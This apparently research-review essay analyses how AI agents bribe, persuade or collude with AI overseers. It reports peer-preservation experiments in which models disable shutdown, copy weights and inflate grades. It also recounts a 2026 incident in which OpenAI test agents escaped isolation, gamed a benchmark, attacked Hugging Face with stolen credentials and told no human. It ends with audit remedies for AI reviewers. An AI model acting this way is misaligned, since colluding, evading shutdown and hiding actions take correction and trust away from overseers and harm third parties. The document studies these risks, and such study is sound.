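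In earlier experiments, researchers trained simpler agents to reward one another for cooperating, and language-model agents now negotiate such payments in words. In *CoopEval* (2026), these agents propose contracts that move part of one player's winnings to another. The paper cites a theoretical result that one-sided promises to pay can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Later designs therefore often require the other player to accept a contract before it takes effect. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents do poorly when the players' positions are unequal, as they always are in cooptation. These payments are trade rather than bribery because the experimenters permit them.

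Experiments with simulated governments come closer to bribery. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave AI agents posts such as the treasury or parliament and had an AI judge look for corruption in the transcripts. Their main measure combines exchanges of value with direct abuse of authority, so it doesn't show how common bribes were. Leaving out the one model that was corrupt in every run, average corruption rates range from 48% to 69% across government structures but from 23% to 93% across models. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under every structure.

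The closest published test of a bribed AI inspector seems to be in *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), where ten models played the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. In the game, merchants carry goods past an inspector and may offer money to avoid a search. Contraband was in 85% of the bags that came with a bribe and 29% of the others, yet the inspectors searched 53% of the bribed bags and 55% of the rest. If they were no better than chance at picking out the bags with contraband within each group, contraband got through in about 40% of the bribed bags and 13% of the others.

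Either the inspectors were lenient because they were paid, or they failed to see that a bribe was a reason for suspicion. The game's results don't show which. The rules also allow inspectors to take bribes, so an inspector that accepts one isn't betraying anyone. Skill at the game had little to do with general ability, since the smallest model came last overall but first in this game.

Outside games, there seems to be no published test in which one AI offers an AI overseer payment for a favourable verdict. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion, deception and coercion of AI overseers, but not payment. They cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond of how language models distinguish threats from offers. That study could help show whether an overseer would see a threat or an offer when a dominant agent makes further computing time conditional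 on approval.

In the verification game, the reward comes from the operator, and neither agent is stronger than the other. An agent that earns points for breaking the operator's rule might reasonably conclude that the operator doesn't take the rule seriously. A secret reward from another agent would give it no reason to think that, so a reviewer might refuse the reward or stop approving bad work sooner after the rewards ended. But a dominant agent could find out what a particular reviewer needs and offer more for the verdicts that matter most, whereas the scoring in these experiments was fixed.

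## Experiments on unequal power and unpaid loyalty among AI agents

Cahyono's agents had identical roles and earned points for approving each other's work. In a real deployment, one agent may control what the others depend on, and an overseer may favour another agent without gaining anything. Researchers have studied unequal power and unrewarded favouritism in separate experiments.

### What a dominant agent takes

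In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had groups of four AI agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round the agents take money out, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left. Taking one more dollar therefore earns the agent about 8 cents in that round and costs each of the other three 25 cents.

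In the basic version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the other versions, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the rest took. This agent is either a "boss", who can still take no more than $30, or a "king", who can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and the instructions say that the announcement need not be true. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models, using the same model for all four agents in a group.

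| Group | Runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds | Average fall compared with equals |
|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 of 55 | |
| One boss | 36 of 55 | 34.5% |
| One king | 15 of 55 | 72.7% |
| One king who can misreport the pool | 7 of 55 | 87.3% |

The $30 limit made a large difference. For the six models Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. When these models played the king, they misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, but the misreporting had no statistically significant further effect on how long the pool lasted. It mainly gave the king more of the money. Kings took an average of 65% of what the others had left when they could misreport the pool, compared with 56% when they couldn't.

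Gemini-3.1-Flash kings who couldn't misreport the pool took an average of 15% of what the others had left, and their groups always survived. Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B kings took everything in the first round. One GPT-4o-mini king found $78 left and took $72, for a payoff of 25.5. Taking $18 would have earned it 21 and let the pool refill completely, so the larger take gained it 4.5 that round and lost it eleven more rounds of income. In a separate test, the same model correctly answered every question about how much an agent can take without shrinking the pool, but it didn't apply that rule as king.

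When Borah replaced the titles with neutral names such as "Agent D", the two models tested behaved almost exactly as before, so they don't seem to have been acting out stories about greedy kings.

### How the weaker agents respond

Many of the weaker agents took as much as they could because they expected the king to leave nothing. One o3 agent reasoned that "the king controls the remainder", so its payoff would be only a third of what it took itself. An o4-mini agent reached the same conclusion by reasoning backwards from the last round. This fits the formal models, in which no agent sacrifices anything for a dominant agent whose restraint it can't rely on.

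GPT-4o groups managed even though they had no way to hold the king to a promise. In one run, the king took nothing in the first round and said this was to signal its long-term commitment. In runs that Borah examined more closely, the other three agents kept to about $12 each and the king to about $15 until the eleventh round. In the twelfth, the king took about $75, reasoning that the future of the pool no longer mattered.

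These agents cooperated for eleven rounds even though they knew which round would be the last. A dominant agent might therefore win the support of an overseer that behaves this way by making promises that the formal models treat as worthless, then break them once it no longer needs the overseer.

These agents couldn't talk, punish one another or make side payments. A king also had little need for the others' support, since it could take the whole pool by itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how dominant agents treat agents they can ignore than of how they would treat an overseer that can block their work.

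### Collusion between unequal models

Sellers who want to keep prices high need each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Two copies of a model with 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, ended up charging 22% more than the competitive price. When a model with 14 billion parameters replaced one of them, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, but the pair took an average of 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

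In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed. The larger model then charged about $1.75 against the smaller one's $1.80, which won it extra customers without starting a price war. The arrangement lasted and was profitable for both, but the larger model benefited more.

Other differences between the sellers did weaken collusion. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when one agent cared only about its current profit, and 7% above when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. Both results match the formal models. A company that pairs a large coding agent with a small reviewer therefore can't count on the difference in size to prevent collusion. Keeping their dealings short, as Tirole suggested for human supervisors, might help more.

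However, the comparison of sizes covers only ten runs with two models that their developer had trained to imitate the same larger model, so the two may have reasoned alike. A frontier model and a cheap reviewer from another company could differ much more.

### Whether the stronger agent gets better terms

A dominant agent that bargains well could win an overseer's support while giving up little in return. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

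The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

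Skill matters much less when one agent simply asks another for something. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent tried to raise money for a cause from another. The second agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

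An overseer resembles the agent holding the money, since it has an approval that someone else wants. A small overseer doesn't have to give in easily. Sadab and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to imitate two agents that almost never gave anything away, and the share it gave fell from 95% to 1%. Training can also accidentally make a model give away more. After they trained another small model on conversations in which it was always the persuader, the share it gave rose from 12% to 84%, because the conversations contained almost no examples of refusal.

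The market and the fundraising game probably differ because both sides gain from a sale, so skilful haggling can shift the price, whereas the agent holding the $100 got nothing in return for a gift. Bribery is more like the market, so the dominant agent's skill could affect how much it pays, but whether the overseer deals with it at all probably depends mostly on the overseer.

A dominant agent would also need to turn knowledge of what an overseer wants into a good offer, which current models don't do reliably. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some bargaining agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood the information and often responded to it, but they didn't reliably get better terms. Their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. A dominant agent with this weakness might offer an overseer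 more than is needed to win its approval.

### Influencing an overseer without paying it

Smith and colleagues measured how often one AI could get another to approve something it should reject. In their three oversight settings, an overseer checked a proposal against a privacy policy, code for a security flaw, or a research report against the study's original plan. They told the agent seeking approval to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer, and compared the results with conversations without that instruction. The table gives the rise in the approval rate in percentage points, averaged over many pairs of models.

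| Instruction | All conversations | Only conversations with a valid attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The estimate from all conversations measures the effect of giving an agent the instruction, whether or not it obeys. The other estimate uses only conversations in which the agent made the attempt and stayed within its instructions. The two estimates differ most for coercion, mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the conversations in which it was told to coerce.

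The estimates for persuasion are close even though they cover quite different conversations. The agents were supposed to persuade without lying, but 57% of these conversations contained a false claim. The estimate from all conversations includes those with false claims, so it measures the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not the effect of honest argument.

The estimate of 15 points from valid attempts may be biased, because models that agree to coerce an overseer may differ in other ways from models that refuse. Smith and colleagues therefore also used the original assignment of instructions to estimate the effect of attempting coercion. This gave 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction, which suggests that 15 is too high.

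Neither column isolates the effect of influence, because conversations with an instruction to influence continued after a rejection, while the others ended at the overseer's first decision. Suppose an overseer has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a request each time it decides, regardless of what the other agent says. Over four independent decisions, the chance of at least one approval is 18.5%, so extra attempts alone would raise approval by 13.5 percentage points. Real decisions in one conversation aren't independent, so the true effect is hard to guess, but the estimate for coercion is small enough that extra attempts might account for all of it.

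Overseers dealt with open pressure fairly well. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and no overseer gave the threat as its reason for approving. False claims were harder for them to resist. An offer of payment might be easy to recognise and refuse because it is as visible as a threat, but it also gives the overseer something it can use. The experiment had no payment condition, so it doesn't show how bribery would compare with the other tactics in the table.

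### Protecting another AI for nothing

An overseer might side with another AI even if that AI does nothing to influence it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model had to evaluate another AI, called its peer, or manage files on a server that held the peer's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer or offered it anything for doing so.

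In one scenario, the model graded a year of financial results that the peer was responsible for. The results showed steady losses, which called for the lowest grade, and that grade meant the peer would be shut down. Other scenarios tested whether the model would disable the shutdown mechanism, move the peer's weights to safety, or grade honestly only when it believed people were watching. All eight models protected peers in at least some of these ways.

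Models protected even uncooperative peers to some extent, but they protected cooperative peers more. The model could read a record of its earlier work with the peer, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. These are the most extreme results, and a typical model in a typical scenario did much less.

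Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The peer survives whether the overseer refuses openly or secretly inflates the peer's grade, but a company can respond to an open refusal by assigning another overseer, while it may never discover an inflated grade.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated parts of the study with five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected cooperative peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because its developer had changed the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer describe the model customers use.

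### Why models might protect each other

Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team didn't know the cause. The models may have been playing a role suggested by the scenario, which was set at a fictional AI company, or repeating patterns from stories about loyal friends. Safety training that teaches models not to harm people might also make them unwilling to harm anything that resembles a colleague. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a statement in which the researchers also mention "something resembling AI solidarity".

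The replication provides evidence against solidarity between AIs. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the record of past cooperation the same. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. This fits a reluctance to cause harm that the models apply too broadly, but role-play could produce the same result, since stories about protecting a human colleague are at least as common as stories about protecting an AI.

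Another possible cause is the wording of the instructions. According to Kahn, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments schemed to avoid their own shutdown largely because their prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that this behaviour almost disappeared without that wording. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such wording, so this explanation doesn't directly apply. But the scenarios did show the model a trust score shortly before it decided the peer's fate, and a model could easily take that as a hint that the score should matter.

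The trust score is also an ambiguous measure of loyalty. A peer's excellent record is some evidence that the peer is useful and that one bad test is misleading. A grader that reads about the record might protect the peer because of this evidence rather than out of gratitude. The evidence can't justify moving weights without permission, but it could explain some of the generous grades.

Some of the behaviour may also be error. In the replication, smaller Qwen3.5 models generally protected peers more than larger ones, and a weak model can move the wrong file by mistake. Error is a less plausible explanation for Kimi K2.5's behaviour. In 99% of the cases in which it acted against its instructions, an AI judge found that its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict and a reason for going ahead.

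### Whether payment adds anything

If an overseer already protects other AIs for nothing, a dominant agent may not need to bribe it. Let *g* be the reward that the overseer would give up to protect the dominant agent without payment. With a bribe *b* and a reward *w* for reporting, the overseer stays silent when

*b* + *g* > *w*.

Suppose the principal offers 60 for a report, and the dominant agent can pay a bribe of up to 50. An overseer with *g* above 60 stays silent without a bribe, while one with *g* below 10 reports even if offered the full 50. A bribe can change the outcome only for overseers in between, and the more they favour the dominant agent, the smaller the bribe they need. An overseer with *g* = 45, for example, needs just over 15.

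Nobody has measured *g*, because the models in the shutdown experiments gave up no reward by protecting a peer. It is probably highest when an honest report would end the other agent's existence. Most oversight has lower stakes. Rejecting a code change only means more work for its author, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, who counted code reviews, found no sign that AI products go easier on their own changes. Payment can therefore add more in routine reviews than in decisions about shutdown.

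Payment can also direct an overseer's favour towards the dominant agent. A model that protects AI peers and human colleagues alike may be as reluctant to harm the dominant agent's rivals, or the people its violation would hurt, as to harm the dominant agent itself. A bribe could give the model a reason to put the dominant agent first. But a dominant agent can also increase unpaid favour by being a good colleague, and a principal can hardly forbid that.

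An offer could even reduce the favour that an overseer would have shown anyway. An overseer that would inflate a grade to spare a struggling colleague might be less willing to do so for one that offers something in return. In that case, *g* falls as soon as the dominant agent makes an offer, and the agent could have done better by offering nothing.

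## How agents recruited each other in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to talk to each other, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Some agents persuaded others to ruin their own chances in the test, offering almost nothing in return. OpenAI hadn't set up the test to study groups of agents, so no experimenter had told the agents to recruit anyone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their private reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

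### Isolated agents find each other

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were meant to work in isolation. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the specified way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another on an internal server that supplied all the agents with software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

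The agents soon found a way to work out any flag without doing the task. Most didn't think this was enough, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, since they expected the grader to find the flag in its transcript. OpenAI used no such grader, and a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

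Hundreds of agents therefore worked on fooling a grader that didn't exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly because the agents hoped to find information about the grader there. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in.

### An agent with a larger budget takes over

Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the founder and much more budget left. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the part of its name that revealed the budget. The new agent asked for the founder's notes and promised credit and cooperation in return. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings. The founder lost little by sharing, since the newcomer was working on the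 same problem and could continue for longer.

PHASEONE[big] then divided the work of fooling the grader among hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues' rough estimate is that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

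PHASEONE[big] had more resources than most, but OpenAI had given it no authority over the others. Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which it transferred budget to another agent or cut one off. Its influence probably came from being able to keep long projects going while other agents came and went. That is much less power than a coding agent has if it sets its reviewer's computing budget. Discoveries also gave agents influence. One of the main coordinators during the attack was the first agent to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers.

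### Recruiting agents to sacrifice their tasks

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. In one, an agent submitted its work early and left behind a program that would report how the grading worked. In another, an agent tried to crash the program it was supposed to break into, hoping that an easier copy would replace it. PHASEONE[big] assigned several long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer for these experiments.

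On 9 July, one agent urged another to try something that might crash it permanently. The second agent announced the experiment but never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the announcement. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The agent KAM1196A had promised to run one of the crash experiments, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but later tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told it that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but decided to go ahead after weighing fairness, the value of the result to others and its own poor prospects.

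Wijk and colleagues pieced the recruiter's message together from two parts and couldn't confirm that KAM1196A carried out the experiment. An agent of the same name was developing a new cheating tool on the morning of 11 July. The recruiter's message has a time but no date, so this work may have come before or after the promise.

The second recruit, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget. Other agents wanted it to end its run immediately to learn more about the grading. It worried that this "forfeits our chance", even though it was poisoned too. The others kept urging it to sacrifice itself, and it concluded that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. Wijk and colleagues found this case late in their work and couldn't determine how it ended.

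The agent that first proposed the grading experiments decided not to run one itself. It had prepared a more ambitious version but deleted it minutes before submitting. It was more than 90% sure that it already had the right flag, and it put the risk that the experiment would spoil its submission at more than 10%. Unlike the two recruits, it thought it still had a good chance of passing.

### What the recruits got in return

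Neither recruit seems to have received a private benefit. The recruiters offered them no budget, no help with their own tasks and no later favours. Later favours would have been worthless anyway, because an agent that ends its run can't collect them. Under the formal models of cooptation, nobody would help on such terms. These agents agreed because they gave weight to what the group would gain and thought they were giving up very little.

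The rule for unpaid favour, *b* + *g* > *w*, can be adapted to this case. Let *b* be a private payment, *g* what an agent would give up to help the group, *q* its own estimate of its chance of passing, and *V* the value of passing. It volunteers when

*b* + *g* > *q* · *V*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *g* is 15. An agent that puts its chance of passing at 5% volunteers without payment, while one that puts it at 40% needs a payment of more than 25. The recruiter tried to lower *q* with only a message, by telling KAM1196A that it was poisoned. A dominant agent could do the same to a reviewer that has already approved a bad change, by telling the reviewer that the company will replace it whatever it does now.

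Here the low estimate of *q* was wrong. Both recruits could have passed by submitting their flags, so they agreed to give up a good score for information about a grader they had mostly imagined. The message to KAM1196A apparently told it to submit a deliberately wrong flag. The recruiter probably believed its own argument, since the mistake was common on the board, but the argument would have worked just as well if the recruiter had been lying.

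The tools, findings and warnings that agents received on the board were a kind of benefit, and KAM1196A's appeal to fairness may reflect a sense of owing something in return. But agents usually posted their findings where everyone could read them, so a recruiter could hardly withhold them from an agent that refused. The two recruitments therefore look more like persuasion within a colluding group than cooptation.

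Agents made private bargains, but very rarely. In one, an agent offered to run a monitoring program for another if the other did the same in return, and the other agreed. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agent taking the group's findings while steering others towards its own tasks.

Deciding to join the attack differed from volunteering for a sacrifice because the attack might help an agent with its own task. An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning during the hour when most joined. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

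| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

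Nearly all of these agents had their own reason, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Other investigators describe the motives somewhat differently. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares the accounts, Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for stored solutions, whereas OpenAI reports that most already had the correct flag and were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

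### Refusals and silence

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. *Deviant Machines* quotes another refusal from OpenAI's report, in which an agent calls the attack "clearly unethical" and adds, "We won't".

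Agents could also restrain each other. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. A single agent's objection could therefore stop a plan, at least when the agent proposing it had asked for consent.

None of the agents told a person what was happening. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until a week later,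 so even one early report could have made a large difference.

This silence is weak evidence about how an AI overseer would behave. OpenAI hadn't assigned these agents to watch each other, and they knew of no reward for reporting and mostly saw no channel for it. In the formal models' terms, their outside option was to carry on with a task they thought they would fail. An overseer with an explicit duty to report might behave differently. But the incident shows that an agent can object to what others are doing, refuse to join them and still not tell its principal.

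### Conflicts and forged names

The agents developed rules for sharing their projects. An agent could own a piece of work, place a hold on it or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked that agent.

But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another found that someone had changed its team's files despite its hold, and suspected recklessness or malice. These disputes were mostly about coordination, since agents that wanted the same result could still get in each other's way.

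Anyone could also post under any name. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody intended. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so readers could check that the same agent had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys for checking their signatures and sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

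The agents used signatures mostly for instructions, such as permission to go ahead or an order to wait. But signatures could also support bribery, because a recipient can punish a broken promise only if it knows who made it. A dominant agent with a verifiable name could build a reputation for keeping such promises, even among agents that had never dealt with it.

### Why these agents may have cooperated so readily

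About 95% of the 700 agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour prompted by a situation could be correlated across copies. An average correlation of only 0.1 would make the 700 agents equivalent to about ten independent ones, by the formula Kohli applied to panels of AI judges.

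Many of the agents also had impossible tasks and wanted the same thing. A general way to fool the grader would have helped all of them, and one agent's success took nothing from another. An agent that wants to bribe a reviewer has to overcome the conflict between their jobs, but these agents mostly had no such conflict.

Training is another possible cause. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so a recruit may have treated a message from the board as an instruction. KAM1196A's thought about obeying the collective fits this explanation as well as it fits loyalty. The help that models gave their peers in the shutdown experiments also fits both explanations equally well, though no peer had asked for it.

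Reproductions of the incident give these explanations some support. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tested publicly available models in similar environments, with notes that appeared to come from other agents. The models rarely asked these agents for help, but did so much more often when the researchers added a sentence saying that the model had been trained to collaborate. GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of cases, while its successor GLM 5.3 did so in 92%. A model's readiness to join a group may depend more on its training than on anything a recruiter offers.

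*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) used several live agents, half of which had tasks they couldn't finish. Listing a shared message board in the agents' configuration was enough for them to start coordinating on it, though no rule forbade messages. Both studies help explain how a group forms, but neither reproduced the unequal budgets or the recruitment of volunteers, so the two stories of sacrifice remain anecdotes.

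Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it and summarise what they found. The same model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have made the recruits seem more generous or the group better organised than they were. OpenAI also had the exact budgets redacted, so outsiders can't tell how unequal the agents were or how much EARLY[big] was ready to give up.

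### A second group without recruiters

Another set of agents cooperated on a public website a few weeks earlier. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to look up answers to a series of timed questions. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to post on the wiki and used it to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Their activity rose sharply on 16 June and almost stopped after 22 June. The investigators believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered.

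Each agent on the wiki ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, according to De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. They built models of how the agents chose where to meet, what to call themselves and how to write a page. In each model, an agent copies what it can see, and a single number controls the process. The models reproduced most of the group's structure, including a few very crowded pages and distinct local styles. A population of agents can therefore look organised without leaders, payments or a plan.

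Copying probably explains part of what happened on the Hugging Face agents' board too. One agent created a personal inbox there, and hours later another saw a similar inbox and copied the idea. But copying doesn't easily explain why KAM1196A changed its mind after a message addressed only to it.

An agent gave up almost nothing by posting an answer on the wiki, whereas a volunteer in the grading experiments could lose its whole task. Help that requires little sacrifice can spread by imitation, but the grading experiments seem to have needed recruiters, who looked for agents that thought they had already lost. The public record doesn't show whether the wiki's agents cared about one another, because it contains only their posts, not their private reasoning.

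## Tested remedies against bribery and their use for AI overseers

Isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident. A company that can't rule out contact between agents needs overseers that stay honest when another agent offers them a bribe. Governments and economists have tried several ways to keep human overseers honest, and one of the best tests took place among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

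### Auditors who don't depend on the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The state regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on.

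In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Because each auditor's accuracy score covered all its factories in the scheme, lying about one could reduce its pay for the others.

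Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, so they passed without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

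Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few factories with extreme readings account for part of that difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely took harsh action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reviews would likewise change a coding agent's behaviour only if the company acted on them.

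Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package and argue that they depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could keep the higher fee and still take side payments, and a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired if they weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus began for every auditor in the scheme at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

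### Independent pay for AI reviewers

An AI company can copy most of this package easily. It can assign reviewers itself, give them computing budgets that the coding agent doesn't control, and recheck a random sample of verdicts. Each budget has to be large enough to run the tests, because a reviewer that can't run them has to guess, even if no one bribes it.

Rechecking is harder to copy in code review because no instrument detects every security hole, whereas the college staff in Gujarat could measure the same smoke with the same equipment. The company could instead plant flaws in the code and see whether the reviewer reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract of this kind, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. The planted flaws would have to look like real ones, or a bribed reviewer could report only the planted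 ones and let the coding agent's own flaws through.

The checkers also have to stay honest. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The company also has to make sure every change gets a review. About three in ten factories submitted no audit report in a given year, with no significant difference between the two systems. A coding agent could avoid honest reviewers in the same way if it decides which of its changes are important enough for review.

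The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. For AI reviewers, rechecking would probably be the main expense. If a careful recheck costs ten times as much as an ordinary review, rechecking 20% of verdicts triples the cost of reviewing.

### Rotating the overseer

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether people bribe less when they keep changing partners. In each of 30 rounds, one player could offer money to a second, who then chose between two options. One option gave the first player an extra 20 points, took 6 from the second and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

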